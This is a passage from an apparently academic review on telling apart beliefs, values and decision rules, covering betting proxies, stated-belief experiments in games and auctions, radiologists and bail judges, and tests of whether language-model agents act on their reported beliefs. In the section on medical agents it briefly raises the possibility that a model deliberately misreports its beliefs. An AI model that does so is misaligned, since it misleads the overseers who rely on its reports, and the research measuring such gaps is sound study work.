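Tsakas's solution for the paralysed man's wife needs weaker assumptions about her values. It uses a *proxy*, an extra event that she doesn't care about once she knows whether her husband has recovered. Suppose he enters a trial of a new drug, and his wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Whether or not he recovers, she won't care which he was given. So we can offer her bets about the placebo that we call off unless he recovers. A dollar is worth the same to her however such a bet turns out, so the extra value she places on money when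 he is well cancels out. We can do the same with bets that we call off unless he stays paralysed.

Suppose these bets reveal a credence of 0.25 that he got the placebo if he recovers, and 0.5625 if he doesn't. We can then work backwards:

1. Let *r* be her overall credence that he will recover during the trial. Her credence in the placebo has to average out at 0.5, so 0.25*r* + 0.5625(1 − *r*) = 0.5, which gives *r* = 0.2.
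2. Her credence that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.
3. Her credence that he will recover if he gets the placebo is therefore 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

A placebo makes no difference to his illness, so her credence that he would recover without the trial is also 0.1.

This calculation requires that she thinks the drug might work, because otherwise the bets would reveal nothing about recovery, and that the drug has no side effects she cares about. If no trial is available, we could tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. Tsakas thinks a suitable proxy is almost always available. But to separate her beliefs from her values, his method has to assume her decision rule, which is that she maximises expected utility. In its basic form, it also assumes that she updates her beliefs by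 the laws of probability.

We can also ask for someone's beliefs separately from her choices, as researchers do with people and with language models. If Beauty sincerely reports a credence of 1/3, we can rule out that she is a halfer who follows EDT. But an answer is also an act, and rewarding her for accuracy would bring back the original difficulty. Suppose that at each waking, she states a credence *x* in heads and pays a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the coin landed heads or *x*² if it landed tails. Researchers often use penalties of this kind, because someone who makes a single report expects to pay least by stating her real credence. This is also true of Beauty if she follows CDT. But if she is a halfer who follows EDT, she counts the penalty for tails twice and minimises

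1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × 2*x*²,

which is lowest when *x* = 1/3. So she gives the same answer as a thirder who follows CDT, just as she accepted the same bets.

### Whether agents have separate parts

All these methods assume that the agent has definite beliefs, values and a decision rule. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz doubts that this is always true of agents who fall short of ideal rationality. In her main example, you are at a restaurant and slightly prefer eggplant to Xi'an noodles. Then you notice that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which you like less than either, and you choose the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have documented many such reversals, which look irrational because adding a dish you won't order shouldn't change which of the other two you prefer.

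Aronowitz adapts two psychological theories so that both describe this behaviour with the same mathematics. In both, your mind takes noisy samples from an underlying ranking of the dishes. According to the *structural* model, that ranking is your real preference, but you have only partial access to it. Noticing that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than a similar dish is a clue that you like them more than you realised. According to the *dispositional* model, your preference is just your tendency to produce such samples, and the ranking is a mathematical abstraction.

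The two models predict exactly the same choices but attribute the problem to different causes. In the structural model, your preferences are consistent but you are partly ignorant of them, which is a problem with your beliefs. In the dispositional model, your choice accurately reflects what you prefer, but your preferences don't form a fixed ranking.

Decision theory can't settle which model is right, because it describes an ideal agent only by what it would do in each situation. Aronowitz thinks that brain scans wouldn't be enough either. If scientists found a tidy ranking of dishes in someone's brain, the dispositional model would look needlessly complicated. But if they didn't find one, the structural model could still be right, because nobody has specified what a preference should look like in a brain. Simplicity favors the structural model for someone whose choices are almost perfectly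 consistent and the dispositional model for someone who is very erratic, but most people seem to be somewhere in between.

Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about looking inside an agent. They imagine that Alice is a computer program. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* 50%, she wants Bob to win. We can easily tell the two programs apart, but only because the programmer has labelled one of the variables as the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone would have to find out what the corresponding signals in a human brain mean, which is close to the gap Aronowitz identifies.

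*Human decision processes are not well factored*, a LessWrong post, argues more broadly that human beliefs, values and decision rules are entangled. For example, people often reject evidence when it comes from political opponents. If we modelled people as rational agents with separate parts and treated such behavior as noise, we would have to add a correction for every newly discovered bias. The post suggests that people don't start with clean beliefs and values but have to work to create them, one topic at a time. One commenter adds that no agent with limited computing power could keep the parts separate, because it couldn't check each piece of evidence against every possible model of the world.

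But the post accepts that the usual division partly works, and another commenter points out that parts can influence each other and still be parts. Suppose a man has put his life savings into a house by a river. He refuses to believe the official flood map because the truth would be unbearable, so his values have distorted his belief. If a neighbour he trusts persuades him the map is right, he buys insurance, whereas Ben already believed the map and never bought any. The division is useful because it predicts what would change each man's behaviour, even if neither has a separate store of beliefs in his head.

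Aronowitz also wants to keep the division. She calls the attempt to combine psychology with theories of rationality important and "perhaps even essential", but thinks it needs further standards for deciding what counts as an imperfect agent's beliefs or preferences, and that these would have to be partly normative, covering matters such as efficiency and partial consistency. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about values through a mathematical argument. Until there are agreed standards, a diagnosis such as "false belief" is safest when it comes with a prediction of what would happen if someone corrected the belief.

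## Studies that measure people's beliefs and choices separately

Someone who overpays for flood insurance may be overestimating a small risk, or may know the risk and give it too much weight. Schwarz argues in *Practical irrationality or epistemic irrationality?* that in many cases like this, people's beliefs are mainly at fault.

Economists often report that people overweight small probabilities. People buy lottery tickets at poor odds, prefer a $90,000 settlement to a 99% chance of $100,000 in court, and pay a lot to avoid an airline whose planes crash very slightly more often. Schwarz accepts that some of this is reasonable, since a passenger may value peace of mind and a gambler may enjoy the possibility of winning. But many ticket buyers seem to overestimate their chances, and some passengers pay to reduce the risk itself. Even when these passengers know the statistics, their credence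 in a crash is too high, and they act sensibly on that credence. Their mistake, according to Schwarz, is to violate the *Principal Principle*, the rule that people should match their credences to the chances they know. This mistake looks like a bad choice because economists usually calculate expected utility with the objective chances instead of the person's credences.

Schwarz suggests more tentatively that the same may be true of framing effects. People are more likely to choose an option described as having a "90% chance of success" than one described as having a "10% chance of failure". The wording seems to change their values, by making them want the option more, but perhaps they want it more only because they haven't fully grasped what the description means.

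Schwarz argues from everyday examples, but he also observes that the same passengers would never pay a similar amount to avoid an equally tiny risk elsewhere. His argument therefore requires their credences to be inflated in some situations but not in others. To test such a claim, researchers need evidence about people's beliefs that doesn't come from the choice they are trying to explain.

### Comparing choices with stated beliefs

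The most direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games. In each game, both players chose one of three options, and each player's earnings depended on both choices. Participants also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each option. A *best response* is an option with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities, whether or not they are accurate.

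Suppose one option pays 80 if the opponent chooses left and 20 otherwise, while another always pays 50. A player who says left is 70% likely should expect 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 from the first option. If she takes the certain 50, she gives up 12 in expectation by her own estimate.

On average, participants failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone who chose at random would best respond about a third of the time. Even using a statistical model that allows for random slips, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected the hypothesis that participants' choices and statements came from the same beliefs.

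The participants' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did, which makes Schwarz's argument harder to extend to games. But this doesn't show that they had good beliefs and a bad decision rule. In an earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. If so, some participants may have worked out what the opponent would do only because the experimenters asked them.

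Other experiments have found more consistency. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found that 67.2% of choices in ten games of the same size were best responses. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists rates from seven studies, ranging from 52% to 89%. The 89% comes from games with only two options, where random choice would achieve 50%. Wolff and Folli think ordinary slips, which they would expect 5–10% of the time, can't explain why most of these rates are so low.

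### Beliefs that don't stay still

Wolff and Folli think many people have no single credence to report. They imagine someone whose colleague offers him a bet on a football match. In the heat of the conversation, he thinks his team has a 60% chance of winning, so he accepts. On the way home he remembers that a top scorer is injured and lowers his estimate to 33%. Over the next few days his estimate keeps changing, although he learns nothing new. If asked, he might say 50%, the same answer he would give about a coin toss, but his estimate for the coin would stay the same from day to day.

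In their model, a person has a range of possible credences, some more likely to come to mind than others. One comes to mind whenever she has to act or answer a question, and she treats it as correct. Suppose a player wins if she chooses a different side from her opponent. Her credence that the opponent will choose left could be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.75, each equally likely to come to mind. The average is 0.55, so she should choose right. If she draws one credence when she chooses and another when she reports her belief, each favours right two-thirds of the time. Her choice and her report therefore agree with probability

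2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 56%, although she responds perfectly to whatever comes to mind.

Wolff and Folli arrived at this model after an experiment in which 55 people each did 24 tasks. In each task, a participant chose one of four labelled boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. Before choosing, participants saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Wolff and Folli expected more information to make people more consistent, but about 68% of choices were best responses however much information people had.

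The model's explanation is that information that agrees with what someone already expects makes her more certain, while information that contradicts it can make her less certain, at least until she has a lot of it. When Wolff and Folli separated these cases using a rough measure of what participants probably expected, they found both effects. They had built the model to fit this experiment, so the fit is weak evidence for it. But they also used it to predict the results of two further experiments. In one, they asked people for their beliefs, waited seven seconds and asked again without giving any new information. Participants often gave different answers, and did so when the model predicted they would. The other experiment, which also asked people how certain they were, gave further evidence that uncertainty reduces consistency.

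Wolff and Folli found that uncertainty still predicted inconsistency after they controlled, in several ways, for how much worse the wrong choice was than the right one. Without these controls, the link might have arisen because uncertain people often face close decisions, where a mistake matters little, and so take less care.

If the model is right, it is hard to tell whether an inconsistent player's beliefs or her decision rule is at fault. Standard decision theory requires her to act on the average of her possible credences. She may fail to calculate that average, or she may lack access to the range of credences she would need to average. In either case, one mismatch between a stated belief and a choice is poor evidence of a bad decision rule. Researchers who ask the same question twice can at least see how much a person's answers vary when the question stays the same.

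### How asking can affect the answer

If stating a belief makes people think harder, it could change the choice that the belief is supposed to explain. In *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (2001), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker therefore varied whether people chose or stated their beliefs first. In the 2008 study, most effects of stating beliefs on later choices were too small to distinguish from chance. Wolff and Folli list that study's rates as 52% in general and 59% when people stated their beliefs first.

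Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found a clearer effect in repeated matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they don't. Asking for beliefs changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only among players whose possible prizes were very unequal. Beliefs inferred from people's play also predicted their choices better than the beliefs they stated. Researchers can avoid influencing a choice by asking afterwards, as Wolff and Folli did, but participants may then report whatever belief would justify what they just did.

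Paying people for accurate beliefs can also distort the beliefs they report. Under the usual penalties for inaccuracy, someone who dislikes risk has a reason to report a credence closer to 50% than her real one. Wolff and Folli instead paid in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so anyone who preferred a higher chance of winning had a reason to be honest. They also paid for the choice in one randomly selected round and the stated belief in another. If both payments had depended on the same round, a participant could have used her stated belief to insure herself against a bad choice.

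### The winner's curse without a seller

Experimenters can remove what people might be mistaken about instead of asking them what they believe. Charness and Levin (2009) did this for a well-known mistake in auctions in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*. When companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated its value most. The *winner's curse* is the tendency to bid too much because one hasn't allowed for this.

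In two leading explanations of the winner's curse, bidders hold false beliefs about other bidders but choose the best bid given those beliefs. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed that bidders correctly predict the range of others' bids but overlook how those bids depend on what the others know. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri proposed that each bidder thinks the others reason less deeply than she does.

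Charness and Levin tested these explanations with a single-player game. A participant sees 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, and the computer shuffles them and turns them face down. She names a bid and picks a card. If her bid is at least the card's value, she pays the bid and receives one and a half times the value. Otherwise, she pays and receives nothing.

The best bid is zero, because a successful bid loses a quarter of its size on average. For example, a bid of 60 succeeds only on cards worth 60 or less. These are worth 30 on average and pay 45, so a successful bid of 60 loses 15 on average. It may look safe because the average card overall would pay about 74. Yet the average bid was between 29 and 39 in the six versions of the session, and between 8% and 40% of bids were zero.

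In a simpler version, half of the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Bidding 99 gives an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99, for an average loss of 24.75. A bid between 0 and 99 costs more than a bid of zero but wins none of the valuable cards. Participants mostly understood this, and with detailed instructions, 91% of their bids were 0, 99 or 100. But only 30% to 59% of bids were zero, depending on the session, and 30 rounds of practice made little difference. Both belief-based theories predict bids of zero in this version, even if participants treated the computer as an opponent.

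Charness and Levin tested whether people bid because doing nothing is boring. They changed the range of card values to 20–119, so that the best bid was 40 and made a profit on average. More than 80% of bids were still too high. They also tested whether people bid because they understood the gamble and liked it, by describing the bids from the two-value games to 86 other people as lotteries. For example, bidding 99 became an even chance of gaining $4.95 or losing $9.90. About 80% chose the lottery that corresponded to the best bid.

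This comparison suggests that most bidders were not seeking risk. However, the people who saw the lotteries made only one choice each, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the 20% who chose badly may have liked the gamble, or been careless with money the experimenters gave them.

Charness and Levin conclude that people struggle to work out what they could infer from a future event, such as a successful bid. The bidders had accurate beliefs about the cards, and people in the lottery experiment mostly chose well once they knew what each option would lead to. The difficulty seems to be in working out a card's likely value *given* that the bid succeeds. We could describe this as a missing belief or as a decision rule that leaves out a relevant condition, as when the student ignored the effect of studying. Schwarz would probably call it a failure to process information. Whatever we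 call it, the remedy is to help people think through each bid. In the 100-value game, more detailed instructions with extra examples raised the share of zero bids by 18–19 percentage points.

The experiment shows that the winner's curse doesn't require false beliefs about other people, but such beliefs may still contribute to it in real auctions. Koch and Penczynski conclude that models of these auctions must allow for both inconsistent beliefs about other bidders and mistakes about what winning reveals. They find that very few participants base their bids on beliefs about the other bidders.

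### What participants need to know

Charness and Levin could call a bid of 99 a mistake because the participants had seen the cards and knew how the payments worked. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that every study of biased decisions should meet this standard. Before blaming poor performance on bias, researchers should check that a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best answer. She would need to know:

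- the possible situations, and how likely each was before she received any further information
- how the information she sees is related to the situation
- which acts are available
- how the researchers will score each act in each situation.

Suppose a study gives people a forecast with a 30% chance of rain and asks whether they would take an umbrella. The researchers assign a penalty of 1 to carrying it and 5 to getting wet, so leaving it behind has an average penalty of 1.5 and taking it is better. A participant who doesn't know these penalties, and who would assign 2 instead of 1 to carrying an umbrella, will leave it at home. The researchers would record an error, although her choice fits the forecast and her own values.

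Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of people who made decisions with the help of AI predictions. In 39 of these, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to support such conclusions in at least one version of the experiment. The other 29 may have found real flaws, but some of their participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

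Studies that ask people to state their beliefs can relax part of this standard. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker compared each choice with the player's own estimate of how likely each of the opponent's options was, so they didn't need to tell players those probabilities. The players still had to know the payoffs and care about them. Even when the instructions are clear, people may not adopt the researchers' scores as their own goals.

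### Reconstructing a monkey's beliefs

Monkeys can't state their beliefs, but Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, estimated some of them from brain activity. They trained two rhesus monkeys to move a computer cursor to targets using only signals from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers chose how the signals moved the cursor:

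new cursor state = *A* × previous state + *B* × neural activity + *b*.

The state is the cursor's position and velocity, and *A*, *B* and *b* are sets of numbers that the researchers fixed, so they knew exactly how any pattern of activity would move the cursor. An animal's *internal model* is its own version of this relationship, used to predict the effect of its signals. If a monkey expects a certain group of neurons to push the cursor right, but they actually push it up and to the right, the monkey will miss the target even though its command was correct given its internal model.

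Golub and colleagues assumed that the internal model had the same form as the real relationship but might have different numbers. They then looked for the numbers that best fitted a monkey that always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was. (The monkey has to estimate the cursor's position because visual information takes at least a tenth of a second to affect its motor cortex.)

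The monkeys reached nearly all the targets, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout route. Differences between the internal model and the real relationship explained about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). On some of the worst attempts, the monkey's signals were pushing the cursor straight towards the target according to its internal model, even though the monkey appeared to have stopped paying attention.

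A model with so many adjustable numbers might make almost any activity look sensible, so Golub and colleagues fitted the model to some attempts and tested it on others. When they scrambled the patterns of neural activity without changing the cursor's movements, the model could no longer explain the errors. A model fitted only to the cursor's movements couldn't explain them either. The monkeys' brain activity therefore revealed expectations that couldn't be inferred from their outward behaviour alone.

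The conclusion still depends on the assumption that the monkeys aimed straight at the target. This assumption fixes their goal and their decision rule in advance, so any consistent error will appear as a false belief. A monkey that understood the cursor perfectly but habitually sent the wrong signals might look the same. Golub and colleagues accept that the brain may also use an *inverse* model, which goes directly from the desired movement to the signals that produce it. An inverse model would be closer to a decision rule than to a belief.

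They also ran 36 experiments in which they changed how some of one monkey's neurons moved the cursor. Its estimated internal model gradually shifted towards the new relationship, and shifted back after they restored the old one. The mismatch shrank but didn't disappear. We would expect these shifts if the monkey was correcting a false belief, although practice can change a habit too.

### Errors in perception

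Experiments on perception let researchers control more of the ingredients of a choice. Rahnev and Denison's division of a perceptual judgment into a likelihood, a prior, a cost function and a decision rule helps to explain why this matters. Suppose an observer must say whether a blurred image shows A or B. An ideal observer answers "A" whenever

P(image given A) / P(image given B) > (P(B) / P(A)) × (cost of missing B / cost of missing A).

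The left side is the likelihood. The right side contains the prior and the costs, and only their product matters. An observer who says "A" too often may therefore believe that A is three times as common as it is, or may mind missing A three times as much as the experimenter supposes. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives an equivalent formula in which the effects of the prior and the payoffs add together. An experimenter can separate the two effects by changing how often A appears while keeping the rewards the same, or by changing the rewards while keeping A's frequency the same.

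Even when people's beliefs and choices are both known, a poor result can have several causes. Earlier experiments had shown that people rely too much on one of their senses when they combine two, and that they earn less than they could in visual searches with unequal rewards. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that these experiments couldn't distinguish a fundamentally wrong strategy from a good strategy carried out imprecisely. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare models with different combinations of faults.

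Information can also be lost before it reaches the decision rule. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which people chose among several alternatives. Yeon and Rahnev concluded that most of the information in people's sensory systems was lost before the decision stage. These people might use a sensible rule and still choose badly, because they could apply it only to a crude summary of what they had seen.

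Correcting someone's beliefs can make her worse off if she also misreads information. Roel and Staab (2021) show this mathematically in *The benefits of being misinformed*. In their medical example, a patient who may have an infection can start treatment, do nothing, or first take a test that is right 75% of the time. The right choice between treatment and no treatment is worth 5 without the test and 4 after it, and the wrong choice is worth 0.

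Suppose the true chance of infection is 50%, and the patient misreads results so often that she acts correctly after only 55% of tests. If she believes the chance is 50% and doesn't know that she misreads results, she values the test at 0.75 × 4 = 3 and immediate treatment at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. She takes the test, which is really worth only 0.55 × 4 = 2.2. If she wrongly believed the chance was 70%, she would value immediate treatment at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and choose it, though it would really be worth 2.5. Her two errors partly cancel, as Cleo's did in the flood example. Roel and Staab find that this can happen only if the person is unaware of her errors.

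### Radiologists and bail judges

Researchers usually can't set the rewards for professional decisions or ask for a credence in every case, but they can compare professionals who receive similar cases. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) uses this method to separate two reasons why some radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often than others. A radiologist may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, or may have a lower *threshold*, meaning that she needs less confidence to diagnose pneumonia.

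If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more people would miss fewer cases. To see this, suppose that three radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | Missed cases | Undiagnosed patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High skill, high threshold | 150 | 90 | 10 | 1.2% |
| High skill, low threshold | 200 | 95 | 5 | 0.6% |
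| Low skill, low threshold | 200 | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |

The last radiologist diagnoses more people than the first and still misses more cases. A different threshold can't explain this by itself, so the two must differ in skill. Chan reports the same pattern among real radiologists in *Selection with Skills*, an early presentation of the research. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had a higher rate of the disease among the patients they didn't diagnose.

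In Chan and colleagues' model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Radiologists treat a missed case as worse than a needless diagnosis, so it makes sense for less skilled radiologists to set a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. Someone who looked only at their diagnosis rates might think they were too cautious, when they were responding sensibly to poor information. Making everyone follow the same guideline would not improve their skill, and Chan and colleagues find that policies that improve skill work better.

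The comparison requires random or nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. Otherwise, one radiologist might diagnose more pneumonia because her patients are sicker. The comparison also requires later information about the patients she didn't diagnose with pneumonia. Even then, the data only narrow the range of possible skill levels and preferences, and the 39% figure depends on the model. A low threshold also doesn't have to reflect a radiologist's values, since she may think pneumonia is more common than it is.

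Similarly, if a defendant released before trial fails to appear in court, the judge may have misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it. She may also have had information that isn't in the records. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test of whether a judge's decisions fit *any* accurate beliefs about risk.

As a simplified example of how such a test can work, suppose a judge releases defendants when she believes their risk of missing court is below some threshold, and uses the same threshold for younger and older people. If her beliefs are accurate, the average risk must be below the threshold among those she releases and above it among those she detains. Now suppose 40% of the younger defendants she releases miss court, while at most 25% of the older defendants she detains would have done so. The threshold would have to be both above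 40% and below 25%, so accurate beliefs cannot explain her decisions, whatever private information she has.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers can limit the possibilities by looking at judges who receive comparable cases and release more defendants. They also have to assume which characteristics affect a judge's values. If her threshold for release could differ for every kind of defendant, almost any pattern of decisions would be consistent with accurate beliefs.

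Rambachan applied the test in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. But a judge could also fail the test because of her values or her decision rule. In the example above, she might know that younger defendants are riskier and release them anyway because she thinks jail does them more harm. Or she might know each defendant's risk but apply no consistent threshold.

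## Tests and incidents involving language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an *agent* when people let its output control something, such as a computer or a character in a game. Because a model can start each session afresh, researchers can change one fact in a case and have it decide again with no memory of the first decision, which they can't do with a bail judge. They can also ask for its beliefs in one session and its choice in another, so that stating the beliefs can't influence the choice, as it may in people. They can look for signs of what the model has registered in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can also edit the evidence, or the model's own reasoning, and rerun the model from that point.

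Rewards are harder to use with language models than with people. Experimenters pay people for accurate beliefs because they can assume that people want money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*) think it would be hard to justify any such assumption about a language model, so they test reported beliefs without assuming what the model values.

### Comparing reported beliefs with diagnoses

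Yamin and colleagues consider cases such as a medical agent that asks patients too few questions. The agent may be overconfident about its diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. Its developer would need to know which, but the agent's reported confidence helps only if that confidence guides its actions.

Four models read descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, or of children who had a fever or kept crying. In one session, a model estimated the probability that the patient had a particular condition. In another, it saw the same description and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Each task had 200 cases, and the models answered each one five times.

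If the reported probability reflects all the model's information about whether the patient is ill, the model's decision shouldn't help us predict who is ill once we know that probability. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 200 patients and diagnoses the condition in 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 are ill, compared with 15 of the other 100, the decisions reflect information that the reported probability leaves out.

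All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the reported probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table gives the average improvement in prediction from adding the decision, and the results of a test of whether decisions shift with beliefs.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks where decisions clearly shifted with beliefs |
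|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. But the results behind the averages differ greatly between tasks. Adding DeepSeek's decision reduced the error by 22% for heart disease and by little or nothing for the other three conditions.

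A model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would pass the other test, so it is also necessary to test whether decisions shift with beliefs. As the reported probability of illness rises, a model should move towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues check whether the model's decisions fit any consistent set of values for how bad a missed illness or a declined decision is, without assuming those values in advance. Nine combinations clearly passed and six were borderline. No set of values fitted Llama's decisions about fever.

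They also prove that, without assumptions about a model's values, its reports and decisions in a single task can support only these two tests. A model that passes both behaves just like some roughly rational agent that holds the reported beliefs, but the model could still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the cause may be how a model makes decisions rather than how it reports its beliefs. If a rational agent's decisions reveal more about who is ill than its reported probabilities do, Yamin and colleagues infer that it must know more than it reports. They assume, however, that the value of a decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model takes fewer risks with older patients, who are also ill more often. Its decisions would then reveal more than its reported probabilities, even if it reported those probabilities honestly.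 The same problem arose with bail judges, who might set different thresholds for different defendants. Yamin and colleagues knowingly count the information revealed by such differences as part of the model's belief.

The model's credence may also vary from session to session, as Wolff and Folli think people's credences do. The decision would then reflect a second reading of the evidence, and two readings usually predict illness better than one. The models did give different probabilities when asked the same question again, so some of their apparent hidden knowledge may be ordinary inconsistency.

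A model's reported beliefs can guide its decisions even if those beliefs are inconsistent with each other. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for patients with and without another symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models often violated this rule by a wide margin, including models that did well on the decision tests.

### Working out the right act and taking another

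Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check whether a model identifies the right action and then takes a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from Google. In a game, the model had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each of which paid a random amount around an unknown average.

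The researchers asked the largest version of Gemma 2 to use a standard method for such games. The method scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. The player first tries every button once, then always presses the one with the highest score. The model had to write down the method, calculate the scores and act on them.

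The model's calculations picked out the right button 87% of the time (an appendix gives 89%), but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them (64% according to the introduction), it instead pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. It can make this mistake only when it has never pressed the right button. The model also did nearly as well as the standard method when it had to try every button at the start. Its main problem therefore seems to be that it explores too little.

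This result fits a model with the right beliefs and a bad decision rule, but it also fits a model with a false belief about the value of exploring. A model can work out what a method recommends without believing that the recommendation is best. This one may have expected a familiar button to earn more over the remaining presses. Schmied and colleagues could have tested this by asking the model, in a separate session, which button would lead to the highest total.

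The smallest model tested had a different fault. When one button appeared many times in the record of past presses, the model pressed it 96% of the time, even though another button had paid more. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Both models could keep pressing a mediocre button, the small one because it copied the record and the large one because it stuck with the best button it had found. Better information about the payouts would do little to help a model that copies its most frequent choice.

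### The belief–action gap

Okcu and colleagues try to measure the mismatch between beliefs and acts without relying on what a model writes. They start with an agent's *expected regret*, which is how much better it would expect to do, by its own beliefs and values, if it could learn the true situation before acting. They divide this into:

- the *belief–action gap*, which is the expected value of the best act by the agent's own beliefs, minus the expected value of the act it takes
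- the *value of perfect information*, which is the expected value of learning the true situation and then choosing, minus the expected value of the best act by its present beliefs.

The flood example, in which insurance costs 10 and there is a 0.2 chance of losing 100, shows how this differs from the earlier split into belief loss and choice loss. Ana's credence in a flood is 0.05, so she expects to lose 5 by declining insurance. If she could find out in advance whether there would be a flood, she would insure only when necessary and expect to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 4.5 to her. In the table, Dan is a new householder who is certain there will be no flood.

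| | Credence in a flood | Act taken | Belief–action gap | Value of perfect information | True expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.05 | Decline | 0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Ben | 0.2 | Decline | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Cleo | 0.05 | Insure | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Dan scores zero on both parts because he acts in line with a false belief and sees no need to check it. He still loses as much as Ben. A small gap therefore means only that an agent's act fits its beliefs. We also have to compare the agent's beliefs with the facts to find out whether a false belief caused a failure.

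Okcu and colleagues applied the measure to gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model saw a complete text map and could write out its reasoning. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and, for comparison, also forced the model to choose each move without reasoning.

They estimated the model's beliefs with *probes*, which are simple programs trained to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its activations. They estimated its values by assigning a number to each situation so that, as far as possible, the model's moves led to situations with higher numbers. With these estimates, they calculated the following averages:

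| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning cut the gap by more than 40%, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's moves fit its beliefs better without making it more certain about its situation.

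But less certain probes could by themselves produce the pattern in the results, a smaller gap and more valuable information. Suppose moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0 in one square, and the reverse is true in another. If the probe assigns a probability of 1 to the model being in the square where up is better, moving right has a gap of 1. If it assigns equal probability to the two squares, both moves have an expected value of 0.5, so the gap is 0 and the value of perfect information is 0.5, even though the model has made the same move for the same reason.

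The probes did get worse after reasoning, identifying the exact square 13.1% of the time in situations outside their training data, down from 34.8%. This might mean that the model became less sure where it was, or only that the information was no longer in the few places where the researchers looked. In the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was correct both times, the gap fell by a similar amount, from 0.514 to 0.288. But the decoded beliefs were less certain after reasoning there too, so this check doesn't rule out the other explanation.

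The estimated values are weaker still. On new situations, they predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. So when a move conflicts with the estimated values, the estimate may be wrong rather than the model's decision rule. The estimate also assumes that the model tends to choose what it values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish this. And because the researchers fitted the values separately with and without reasoning, the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

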